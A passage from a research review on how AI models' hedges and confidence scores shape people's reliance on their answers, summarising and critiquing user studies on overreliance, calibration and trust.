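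This interpretation is based on an unplanned analysis of fewer than a hundred people per group, and the difference between the two groups' unhedged answers might not replicate. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that the first person may strengthen whatever message it carries, since earlier research on persuasion found that it engages people more. If so, "I'm not sure" would discourage reliance more than "it's unclear", and "I'm sure" would also encourage more overreliance than an impersonal equivalent.

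The experiment gives little sign that people take the absence of a hedge as an endorsement when other answers carry one. Overall agreement with unhedged answers was 79.5% in the first-person group and 84.7% in the impersonal group, close to the 80.9% among people who never saw a hedge. One participant did write, however, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time".

### The same caution with a better system

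Indiscriminate caution suits an AI that is wrong half the time, because every second check can turn up an error. Suppose instead that the system is right 95% of the time and hedges every answer, and that people react as they did to individual hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In 100 answers, first-person hedges would lead people to drop about three right answers (3.0% of 95) and correct about 0.4 wrong ones (8.4% of 5). Impersonal hedges would lead them to drop eleven right answers and correct fewer than one wrong one.

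If hedging moves agreement with right answers down by *d<sub>r</sub>* and agreement with wrong answers down by *d<sub>w</sub>*, hedging everything raises accuracy only when the system's own accuracy is below

$$\frac{d_w}{d_r + d_w}$$

The threshold is 8.4/(3.0 + 8.4), or 74%, for first-person hedges and 57% for impersonal hedges. A system above the threshold does better without blanket hedges.

The exact thresholds deserve little weight. The 3-point loss on right answers could be noise, and the comparison with the group that saw no hedges shows no loss. People would presumably also learn to trust a system that was nearly always right, and its few errors might be harder to catch. The claim that hedging takes up people's time is easier to defend. People in the impersonal group spent 0.39 minutes longer on hedged answers than on unhedged ones. If a system that is right 95% of the time hedged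 every answer, that would add 39 minutes over 100 answers, only five of which would be wrong. Someone who gets 74% right by searching alone has little reason to go back to searching whenever such a system says "it's unclear."

The experiment therefore supports hedging only where a system is unreliable and the user can check its answers. For a reliable system, any benefit has to come from hedging the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

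### Hedges that land on errors

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how the wording of an AI's answer alone affects whether people rely on it. They asked 25 people about 106 obscure capital cities. For each city, an AI called Marvin gave only the opening of its answer, such as "I think it's", and participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after confident openings and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time after hedged ones. When the opening didn't mention confidence, as in "The answer is", they also relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time.

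The gap of about 80 points between hedged and plain openings in the Marvin study is much larger than the 6-point fall in agreement in the medical experiment. Participants in the medical experiment read a full answer with reasons and links, had to commit to yes or no, and saw hedges on only half the answers. Marvin's users saw only a phrase and could choose the alternative without penalty. The Marvin result is better evidence of what a phrase means to people than of how much it would sway them in ordinary use.

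Zhou and colleagues then let new participants see the whole answer and play 50 rounds with feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. For one group, Marvin hedged every wrong answer and sounded sure of every right one. These participants made the best choice 97% of the time. That figure is inflated because the researchers had removed the worst-performing fifth of participants as likely spammers, but people can almost certainly follow hedges that are always reliable.

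Real systems can't limit their hedges to the answers they get wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared hedges placed perfectly in this way with hedges that a model could have placed itself. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks one out of 24, but the person can't see which one. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and chose whether to accept each move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

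| The AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges placed only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

Participants who saw only the original messages could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding a description of the piece helped, because participants could compare it with the instruction. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves, and to none of the right ones, cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points. Participants still accepted most of the right moves, but this is partly a result of how the hedges were assigned.

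The method in the last row is closer to what a real product could do. The researchers asked the model for its probabilities over the pieces and added a hedge whenever these were spread widely. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% of all moves. On the 13 right moves, acceptance fell from 87% with the description alone to 49% with the hedge. On the 29 wrong moves, it fell from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance. The figure for right moves comes from very few cases, but the results give no sign that people could tell when a hedge was misplaced.

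Misplaced hedges did more harm in the puzzle than in the medical experiment, where agreement with right answers fell by only 3 to 12 points. The puzzle's participants had no independent way to check a move, so they could not confirm a right one they had begun to doubt. Declining a move also had milder consequences than submitting a wrong medical answer, because asking the AI to verify counted as declining. Poelitz and colleagues mistakenly describe the earlier medical study as finding that hedges did not improve accuracy, but their own results show why hedges can't be assumed to improve it.

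The hedges that models write unprompted are only a weak guide to which answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, once in full and once with a necessary detail missing. Of the answers with a hedge, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of those without one. But the models hedged only about one answer in six, so someone who checked only the hedged answers would miss 75% of the errors. The AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models hedged their wrong answers at similar rates whether the question was incomplete (27%) or complete (22%).

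Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in models from 2023 that they had told to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions. Those models were right on 53% of their confidently worded answers and 32% of their hedged ones. The questions and instructions differ too much to establish a trend, but models do not obviously hedge more selectively than they did three years earlier.

### Newer experiments on wording

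No one seems to have directly replicated the medical experiment using hedged answers from 2025 or 2026 models. The closest study is *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, which gave 192 people similar medical questions, again with an AI that answered half of them correctly. It used answers from GPT-4o mini, showed uncertainty as numerical scores instead of words, and found no reliable gain in accuracy.

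Wording can also change how carefully people read without changing whether they agree. For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgment, with its reasoning, on whether the behavior in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. They planted a gap, a contradiction or an invented detail in much of the reasoning, and randomly assigned each text a hedged, neutral or confident tone. A confident tone lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 39% compared with a neutral one. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system did not change measurably.

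The result may not carry over to medical facts, because moral verdicts have no answer key and someone can find a hole in an argument while still accepting its conclusion. It does support the idea that tone works partly by changing how inclined people are to check. However, the finding concerns confident wording and doesn't establish that adding hedges to neutral text would make people catch more errors.

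Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play a version of Codenames, a game in which players use clues to guess words, with help from a simulated language model. The researchers varied how uncertain the model's advice sounded. Medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than high or low uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate.

Medium uncertainty worked best whether the advice was accurate or not, which suggests that the tone mattered in itself, perhaps by keeping players involved without putting them off the advice. If players had treated the wording as evidence about accuracy, sounding sure should have worked better for an accurate assistant and sounding unsure for an inaccurate one. In interviews, players did notice that the same wording suited accurate and inaccurate advice differently. But the game has little at stake, so this result doesn't show how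 often a medical assistant should hedge.

### Whether hedges drive people away or wear off

A developer might object that users will leave a system that keeps doubting itself, perhaps for one that is more confident and no more accurate. The most direct evidence for this is the drop in willingness to use the system in the first-person group, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. People also tend to favor confidence when choosing between pairs of AI answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. On its scale of how strongly votes favor a trait, confident statements scored +0.10, almost as high as factual correctness at +0.11, while admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05.

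These preferences can feed back into the models, because developers often train a reward model on human choices and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Zhou and colleagues found that raters in several such datasets chose hedged texts slightly less often than plain or confident ones. They then tested an openly available reward model on just the openings of answers about capital cities. Plain openings scored highest, averaging 4.03, while confident ones averaged 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models hedged more than they claimed certainty before this kind of training and did the opposite afterwards.

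Other evidence weakens the objection. Impersonal hedges did not lower willingness to use the medical system, and players in the word game were most satisfied with medium uncertainty. The interviews in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggest that overconfidence is worse for a developer than underconfidence. People found low confidence on a correct answer confusing but acceptable, whereas they said high confidence on a wrong answer damaged their trust and would put them off using the system again. The interview answers about future use and the willingness score both reflect only what people intend to do. None of these studies measured whether people came back after weeks of hedged answers, which would be stronger evidence.

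Damage from excess hedging may also be easier to repair than damage from overconfidence. In another version of Zhou and colleagues' capital-cities game, Marvin hedged on five right answers during the first 20 rounds and then used hedges accurately. Participants averaged 66% during the faulty rounds and 98% afterwards. When Marvin instead sounded sure on five wrong answers, participants averaged 76% at first and only 86% later, although the later rounds were equally accurate in both versions. Each group had only 25 people, and they learned after every round whether they had chosen well, which ordinary users rarely do.

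People may also stop noticing hedges that appear all the time. The standing warnings on chatbots are a discouraging precedent. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* points out that all the major platforms display them, yet users often accept wrong answers. The hedging experiments barely test whether people tune out hedges in the same way. The medical study lasted only eight questions. In the capital-cities game, people who saw only accurate hedges heeded them more over time, relying on 7% of hedged answers in the early rounds and about 1% after round 20. But those hedges always marked an error, so heeding them always helped. Hedges scattered at random would give no information about which answers were wrong, and users would be right to ignore them.

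## What confidence scores do when they are accurate and when they are not

A confidence score that is usually higher on right answers should help people decide which answers to check. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested such scores with 72 participants in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Participants trusted a model more when its score was above 80% and less when it was below 60%, but the scores did not make their final decisions more accurate.

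The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both the participants and the model. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its high-scoring cases and 60% of its low-scoring ones, with equal numbers of each. A person who would be right on 80% and 50% of them gains nothing by taking over the low-scoring cases, but a person who would be right on 75% of both raises joint accuracy from 75% to 82.5% by doing so. The value of an accurate score therefore depends partly on whether its reader has knowledge that the model lacks.

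The usefulness of a confidence score also depends on how it combines with the reader's own certainty. Answers an AI gives with 80% confidence can be right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time when the person also feels sure and 65% when they don't. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played an online card game with an AI's help. Adjusting the scores to be accurate at each level of the players' own confidence made the AI's help more useful.

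### Information that people leave unused

Even when scores contain useful information, people may not use it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 students ten visual puzzles each. One group worked without AI and solved 25%. The other four groups had an AI that was right on six of the ten puzzles, and they solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw the AI's probability for every option did best, but with only 20 students per group, the differences among these four could be due to chance.

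The researchers then applied a rule to that group's answers that used the AI's answer if its top two probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise kept the student's. This raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, though that may overstate the improvement because they devised the rule afterwards. The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. The rule accepted the AI's answer in 95% of those cases, while the students accepted it in 76%. The students had been rejecting right answers even when the AI's probabilities clearly favored those answers.

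In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. Some students also saw the probabilities the model gave for its answers, which were often very high for wrong ones. These students got 47% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answers.

Some evidence does suggest that showing a model's uncertainty helps people make decisions. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), 445 people classified individuals from census, credit and school records. Those who saw the model's uncertainty alongside its prediction were slightly more accurate than those who saw the prediction alone, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). In a second experiment with 600 people, it made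 no difference whether the display showed one figure or a range, or whether it used a needle or dots.

The researchers describe these displays as carefully calibrated, but one of their checks is weak evidence of calibration. They show that the squared error of the model's probabilities was low when its prediction was right and high when it was wrong. With two options, this happens even in a badly calibrated model, because the squared error is below 0.25 whenever the right option gets more than half the probability. Their result is stronger evidence that displaying uncertainty can help than that calibration was the reason it helped.

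In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibrating a model changes how people act on its forecasts. In one of their two tasks, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the model cut its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but this alone did not bring people's decisions significantly closer to the forecasts.

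Prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risks, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. By the formula that Nizri and colleagues used, a stated 90% has the effect of about 79%. To offset this, they stated more extreme figures than the calibrated ones, and people's decisions then followed the forecasts more closely than with any other version. Ratings of trust did not differ between versions.

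People can follow a forecast more closely without making better decisions, and the adjusted figures were no longer calibrated. In 2022, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported a similar effect on accuracy, finding that making an AI appear more confident than it was could improve people's answers. This works only if people discount the scores and the AI deserves more weight than they give it. If an AI is often highly confident in wrong answers, exaggerating its confidence makes those answers more persuasive too.

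### Labels that match the answer and labels that don't

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI gives wrong answers with high confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered alone and rated their own confidence. They then saw an AI's suggestion, marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change both their answer and their rating. The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that half were right, compared with the 26% that people had answered correctly alone in a pilot study.

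The confidence label matched the suggestion on eight puzzles, meaning it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. It was mismatched on seven and medium on five. Accuracy rose by 20 points on the matched puzzles and by 2 points on the mismatched ones, though the 2-point change could be due to chance.

| Label | Appropriate reliance | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Rated usefulness (1–4) |
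|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 2.21 |
| Mismatched | 0.25 | 0.46 | 6.29 | 2.09 |
| High | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium | 0.43 | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low | 0.27 | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

Appropriate reliance is a share of all cases. A case counts if the person gave a right final answer after wrong advice, or corrected a wrong first answer after right advice. If the first answer, the advice and the final answer were all right, the case counts only if the person became more confident, and if all three were wrong, only if the person became less confident.

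Automation bias concerns people who started out right and got wrong advice. It is the odds that they ended up wrong divided by the odds that they stayed right, so a figure below 1 means that most resisted the advice. Conservatism bias concerns people who started out wrong and got right advice. It is the odds that they stayed wrong divided by the odds that they ended up right.

Treated as simple ratios of counts, these figures imply that people accepted correct advice about 65% of the time when it was labeled high confidence and 14% when it was labeled low confidence. After wrong advice, they gave up a correct answer about 32% of the time when the label was high and 12% when it was low.

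Everyone in the experiment used the same system, so it did not compare a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one, although the paper presents it that way. The system's high or low confidence label matched whether its answer was right on 8 of 15 puzzles, about what chance would produce. Fregosi and colleagues call a single suggestion "calibrated" if it is right and confident or wrong and unconfident. But calibration is a property of many answers together, and even a perfectly calibrated system makes some confident errors, which their definition would count as miscalibrated.

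Part of the 20-point gain follows from this definition. Suppose people accept advice more readily when the label is high but otherwise can't tell good advice from bad. They will tend to accept right advice and reject wrong advice on the matched puzzles, and do the reverse on the mismatched ones. If their first answers are right 26% of the time and each set has equal amounts of right and wrong advice, the rates above produce gains of about 22 points on the matched puzzles and about 1 point on the mismatched ones, which is almost what Fregosi and colleagues found.

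The puzzles may explain some of the rest. Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and labels, so the matched puzzles may have been ones on which good advice was easier to recognize. Having 184 participants doesn't solve this problem when there are only 20 puzzles. The first three puzzles also had no wrong or mismatched advice, so people saw more of the matched advice while they were fresh. Automation bias was lower for medium labels than for low ones, which suggests that the puzzles did matter, because people should have been more willing to follow wrong advice with a medium label.

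In the experiment, people responded strongly to labels that carried almost no information. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly sensed the mismatches, because they rated matched advice as more useful. That difference was only 0.12 points on a four-point scale, while advice labeled high-confidence scored 0.61 points above advice labeled low-confidence.

### Scores that run too high or too low

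Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, compared whole systems. They asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 70% of the photos for every group, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around their group's average.

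"Well calibrated" here means only that the AI's average score equaled its accuracy, so an AI that gave every photo a score of 70% would also have counted as well calibrated. The experiment therefore measures what happens when average confidence is too high or too low, whereas Fregosi and colleagues mainly measured what happens when confidence is high or low on the wrong answers.

After ten practice photos without feedback, participants said whether the AI's scores were too low, about right or too high. Only 29% of the underconfident AI's users and 26% of the overconfident AI's users answered correctly, fewer than the third expected from guessing. Most thought the scores were about right. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the AI, but they behaved differently on the next 30 photos. The table also includes a later experiment in which Li and colleagues told people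 about the miscalibration.

| | AI underconfident | AI well calibrated | AI overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, not told | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, told | 44.9% | 58.8% | 46.1% |
| Overreliance, not told | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Overreliance, told | 32.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Underreliance, not told | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Underreliance, told | 80.3% | 72.7% | 80.4% |
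| Gain in accuracy (points), not told | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Gain in accuracy (points), told | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Trust in the AI's predictions (1–7), not told | 4.99 | 5.17 | 5.22 |
| Trust in the AI's predictions (1–7), told | 4.42 | 5.01 | 4.42 |

Overreliance here means switching to a wrong answer from the AI, and underreliance means failing to switch to a right one. These rates can't all be shares of the same cases, because people who ignored 73% of the right advice and accepted 28% of the wrong advice would have switched in 27% to 28% of disagreements, not 57%. The rates can be used to compare groups, but not to tell how often people made each mistake.

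People using the overconfident AI followed more of its wrong answers, and people using the underconfident AI rejected more of its right ones. Both groups gained significantly less from the AI than people whose AI was well calibrated. People without help get about 65% of these photos right, so the well-calibrated group probably got around 77% right, compared with 70% for the AI alone. The group could do better than the AI because people and the AI were often wrong on different photos, which does not seem to have been true in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment.

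### Telling people that the scores are off

For the second experiment, Li and colleagues recruited another 126 people. Before the practice photos, each participant read that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an explanation and an example. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. After each practice photo, they learned whether their final answer was right. At the end of practice, they learned how accurate they and the AI had been.

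About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI could now identify the problem. The other quarter could not, even though they too had read the answer at the start.

The warning about overconfidence reduced overreliance from 41% to 32%. But people also passed up more right answers, so their accuracy improved hardly any more than it did without the warning.

The warning about underconfidence meant that the AI was more accurate than its scores suggested, so participants had reason to follow it more often. They followed it only slightly more often, a difference that could be due to chance, and their trust in its predictions fell from 4.99 to 4.42. Participants who distrusted the scores also tended to distrust the predictions (r = 0.65). They seem to have taken the warning as a reason to doubt the AI in general instead of using it to correct the scores.

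The examples in the warnings may have contributed. They described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, or claims 70% and is right 90% of the time. Both gaps are 20 points, but the actual gaps were 10. Someone who took the first example literally would read a score of 80% as 60%, a little below their own accuracy, and would have good reason to ignore the AI. This can't explain the response to the underconfident AI, because a 20-point correction would raise a score of 60% to 80%.

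People received the warning and the feedback together, so we can't tell which caused the changes. The two experiments also ran one after the other, with no random assignment between them. Repeated feedback may work better than a general warning, since people in *Learning to Trust* (2026) learned from it to correct for miscalibrated scores. A warning could also state how often the AI is right at a given confidence level, for example that it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, but Li and colleagues did not test a warning like that.

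### Clinicians

Doctors have more knowledge to compare with an AI's score than people guessing about city photos do. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students an AI's diagnostic recommendations with no, moderate or extensive information about its uncertainty. Both the moderate and extensive information improved participants' understanding of the system and their mental load, and these changes statistically accounted for the effect on appropriate reliance. The extensive information did not make the system seem more transparent.

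Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount works best. Their evidence is weak because they had only about 34 people per group and did not vary understanding or mental load directly. People who understood the system better may have relied on it more appropriately for other reasons, such as greater medical skill.

An AI's displayed certainty may hardly affect how sure clinicians are of their own judgment. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, when clinicians could see the AI's certainty, they rated their confidence in their own diagnosis at 7.82 on average for images where the AI was certain and 7.69 where it wasn't. When they couldn't see it, the averages were 7.54 and 7.47. Displaying the AI's certainty widened the gap by only about 0.06 points. These ratings don't show whether clinicians changed their diagnoses.

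Another study of dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, did record their decisions, although it did not test confidence displays. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist left the error uncorrected in 1,245 of them. In 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist gave up the right diagnosis in 82. For professionals like these, an accurate score would help mainly by making them take the AI's right answers more seriously.

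### What people think the uncertainty is about

An AI's prediction may be uncertain because the outcome is partly random or because the model hasn't learned enough about similar cases. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) describe a 240-person experiment on health insurance costs. People relied on predictions less when they learned of either kind of uncertainty, and randomness reduced reliance more than gaps in the model's learning did.

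This is probably backwards. Randomness in medical costs makes people's estimates worse as well as the AI's, so it gives them little reason to prefer their own. They have a better reason when the model lacks information, because they may have that information themselves. An ideal user compares the AI's chance of being right with their own, but these participants may have reacted only to how uncertain the AI seemed.

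People also disagree about what a confidence score means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, some participants took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate, and others how closely the answer followed its source. Several shifted between these meanings during their interview.

The same researchers then showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. On a five-point scale for accuracy, people rated answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. High confidence raised ratings whether the answer was right or wrong. Correctness made the same difference as confidence, with right answers rated at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62.

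A difference of 0.15 is small, given that one of the displays showed either 85% or 30%. In the city-photo experiment, a 20-point difference in the AI's average score produced a 29-point difference in how often people switched to its answer. The two studies differ in many ways, but people's ratings of a single screenshot may not predict well what they do when they choose between their own answer and the AI's.

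### Whether false confidence does more harm than false doubt

In Li and colleagues' first experiment, confidence scores that were too high and scores that were too low reduced people's accuracy by about the same amount. Compared with the well-calibrated AI, people's accuracy was 4.7 points lower when scores were ten points too high and 5.4 points lower when they were ten points too low.

The balance changes with the person's own ability. A low score on right advice does damage only if the person started out wrong, and a high score on wrong advice only if they started out right. If *a* is the person's accuracy alone, the expected loss of correct answers per suggestion is

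$$\text{false doubt: } (1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{accept}} \qquad \text{false confidence: } a\,\Delta_{\text{abandon}}$$

where Δ<sub>accept</sub> is the fall in how often people accept right advice, and Δ<sub>abandon</sub> is the rise in how often they give up a right answer. The rates in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment put these at about 51 and 19 points. For people who solve 26% of the puzzles alone, false doubt costs 38 correct answers per 100 suggestions and false confidence only 5, because they have few right answers to lose. For someone who is right 90% of the time, the costs are 5 and 17. The two are equal at an accuracy of about 73%.

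Experts may not respond to labels as these participants did, and the dermatologists' reluctance to switch suggests that both effects would be smaller for experts. The comparison is also per suggestion, so it does not account for how often each error can occur. A system that is nearly always right has many more chances to understate its confidence in a right answer than to overstate its confidence in a wrong one.

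A wrong answer may also damage trust more when the chatbot stated it with high confidence. In the large experiment, participants learned whether the chatbot's answer was right after they had rated it. Trust fell by 0.57 points on average among those who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence, and the gap was larger when the answer was wrong. But people who had seen high confidence also tended to trust the chatbot more to begin with, so the larger drop doesn't establish that they ended up trusting it less than people who had seen a wrong answer stated with low confidence.

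Participants in these comparisons could only accept, reject or rate an answer, not check it. Where people can look things up, a low score on a right answer may only make them spend a few minutes checking before they accept it, while a high score on a wrong answer can stop them from checking at all. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

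## What outweighs the confidence statement

People deciding whether to follow an AI's answer usually have more to go on than its stated confidence. They may have their own opinion, know how often the system is right, read its reasons, or form an impression from its manner. Any of these can outweigh the confidence statement, sometimes rightly.

### The person's own confidence

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question. The person's chance of being right is *a*, the AI's is *c*, and their errors are independent. One of them must be right, and the odds that it is the AI are

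$$\frac{P(\text{AI right})}{P(\text{person right})} = \frac{c/(1-c)}{a/(1-a)}$$

The same confidence score can be a good reason for one person to switch to an AI's answer but not for another, depending on how likely each person is to be right on their own. If an AI is 80% likely to be right and a person is 60% likely, the AI is right in 73% of their disagreements, so the person should switch. If the person is 90% likely to be right, the AI is right in only 31% of their disagreements, so the person should not switch.

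*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) describes a 2022 finding that whether people accept advice depends on the gap between the AI's confidence and their own. People seem most likely to adopt advice when the AI is very confident and they are not.

In the 2023 experiment, 135 people sorted 192 noisy images into 16 categories and marked their own confidence as low, medium or high before seeing an AI's advice. About half saw only the AI's top answer. The rest saw all 16 options, shaded by the AI's confidence in each. The surer people were of their first answer, the less often they changed it. When the AI was better than people, the shading lowered the odds of changing an answer by 30% and raised the odds of a right final answer by 14%. When the AI was worse than people, the shading raised the odds of changing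 an answer by 56%, even among people who were sure of their first answer, and lowered the odds of a right final answer by 23%. That AI was also the worst calibrated, which may be why its scores misled people. The shading also showed the AI's second and third choices, so confidence may not explain the whole difference.

Cohen and colleagues measured the effect of self-confidence more exactly in a small exploratory analysis. They had 27 students solve visual puzzles, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and then see an AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the student and the AI disagreed, each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42% (odds ratio 0.58). Students adopted it 82% of the time at the lowest confidence and 36% at the highest, a drop of 46 points. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, acceptance of right advice differed by a similar amount, 51 points,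 between high and low AI confidence labels. The comparison is loose, because the puzzles differed and Cohen's students saw no confidence score for individual answers, only a note that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

People who know the answer should resist the AI's advice, but these students were more confident than their results justified. Their confidence averaged 3.66 out of 5, and they got 37% of the puzzles right. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) argues that displaying an AI's confidence often achieves little because people weigh it against their own poorly calibrated confidence. Low self-confidence can mislead people too. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), confident people accepted 16% of the AI's recommendations. People who were not confident accepted 40%, even when the AI's stated accuracy was 51%.

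Self-confidence also changes once people have seen the AI's advice. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a dinner party and let them request a plan written by GPT-4. Those who requested it tended to have more confidence in generative AI and less in themselves. In a second study of 300 people, the researchers gave the advice to a randomly chosen group, and receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. This extra confidence was not well justified, because the researchers had deleted a key step from every AI plan. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but failed to check it thoroughly and missed key information. The AI never stated any confidence, so the ratings of the AI reflect only people's own opinions of it.

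Other studies found that advice affects people's confidence in their own decisions. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence was closer to the AI's in their final decisions than in their initial ones. *What's the Difference?* (2026) found that people diagnosing themselves with an AI's help became much more confident when it agreed with them. When it contradicted them, many changed their diagnosis, but their confidence barely fell. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people became more confident even after receiving advice that differed from their own view and was usually wrong.

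People's confidence in their own judgment is separate evidence only if they form it before they see the AI's advice. Someone who reads the AI's answer before judging how sure they are may count the AI's confidence twice, since it can influence their own.

### The system's record

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) tested whether people are influenced more by a model's overall accuracy or by its confidence in a particular answer when they see both. In the study, 1,224 people predicted whether speed-dating participants would want to see their date again. For each of 40 cases, people made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and confidence score, made a final prediction, and estimated the chance that the model was right.

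The researchers randomly varied three things. The model's confidence scores were all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%. Its stated accuracy, from an earlier test on a large data set, was 60% or 90%. Its accuracy on the first 20 cases, which people learned only after finishing them, was 55% or 95%. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the higher level of each raised four measures over the last 20 cases.

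| | Confidence scores | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that the model is right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the model | no clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the model's answer | no clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | no clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores changed what people believed about the model's predictions but not what they did. The model's observed record had by far the largest effect on switching.

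The evidence that stated accuracy outweighs confidence is weaker. In the first 20 cases, before people knew the model's record, higher confidence scores raised switching by 0.15 standard deviations among people with the less accurate models, and higher stated accuracy raised it by 0.17. In Rechkemmer and Yin's supplementary analysis, confidence accounts for 0.5% of the variation in switching and stated accuracy for 0.8%. One result just misses statistical significance and the other just reaches it, so they are a poor basis for ranking the two factors. Among people with the more accurate models, however, higher confidence scores had no effect on switching.

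Rechkemmer and Yin offer two explanations for why people's beliefs changed but their behavior didn't. People may trust confidence less than accuracy because they treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's own estimate. Or they may switch only when their belief passes a threshold. Among people with the less accurate models, higher confidence scores raised belief by about seven points in the first 20 cases, but someone who switches at 60% would switch at both 65% and 72%. The change in belief may also be partly superficial, since people gave their estimate on the same 0-to-1 scale as the model's score, just after reading it.

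The design is another reason, because each person saw scores from only one range. Someone who knows that a model is right 90% of the time, and then sees only scores between 50% and 80%, can conclude that its scores run low. The general level of the scores then adds nothing to what they already know, although differences between scores might still help. The experiment tested only whether people respond to the general level, which they had good reason to disregard. In Li and colleagues' city-photo experiment, where people at first had no accuracy figure, higher average confidence did increase switching.

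Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people gave too much weight to a record of only 20 cases. The worry is fair, because every model got 80% of the remaining cases right, whatever its earlier record. But the record was strong evidence against some of the stated figures. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer of 20 cases right less than once in 10,000 tries. People who had seen such a result were right to doubt a stated accuracy of 90%, and a higher stated accuracy increased switching only when the observed record was good.

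### Explanations and evidence

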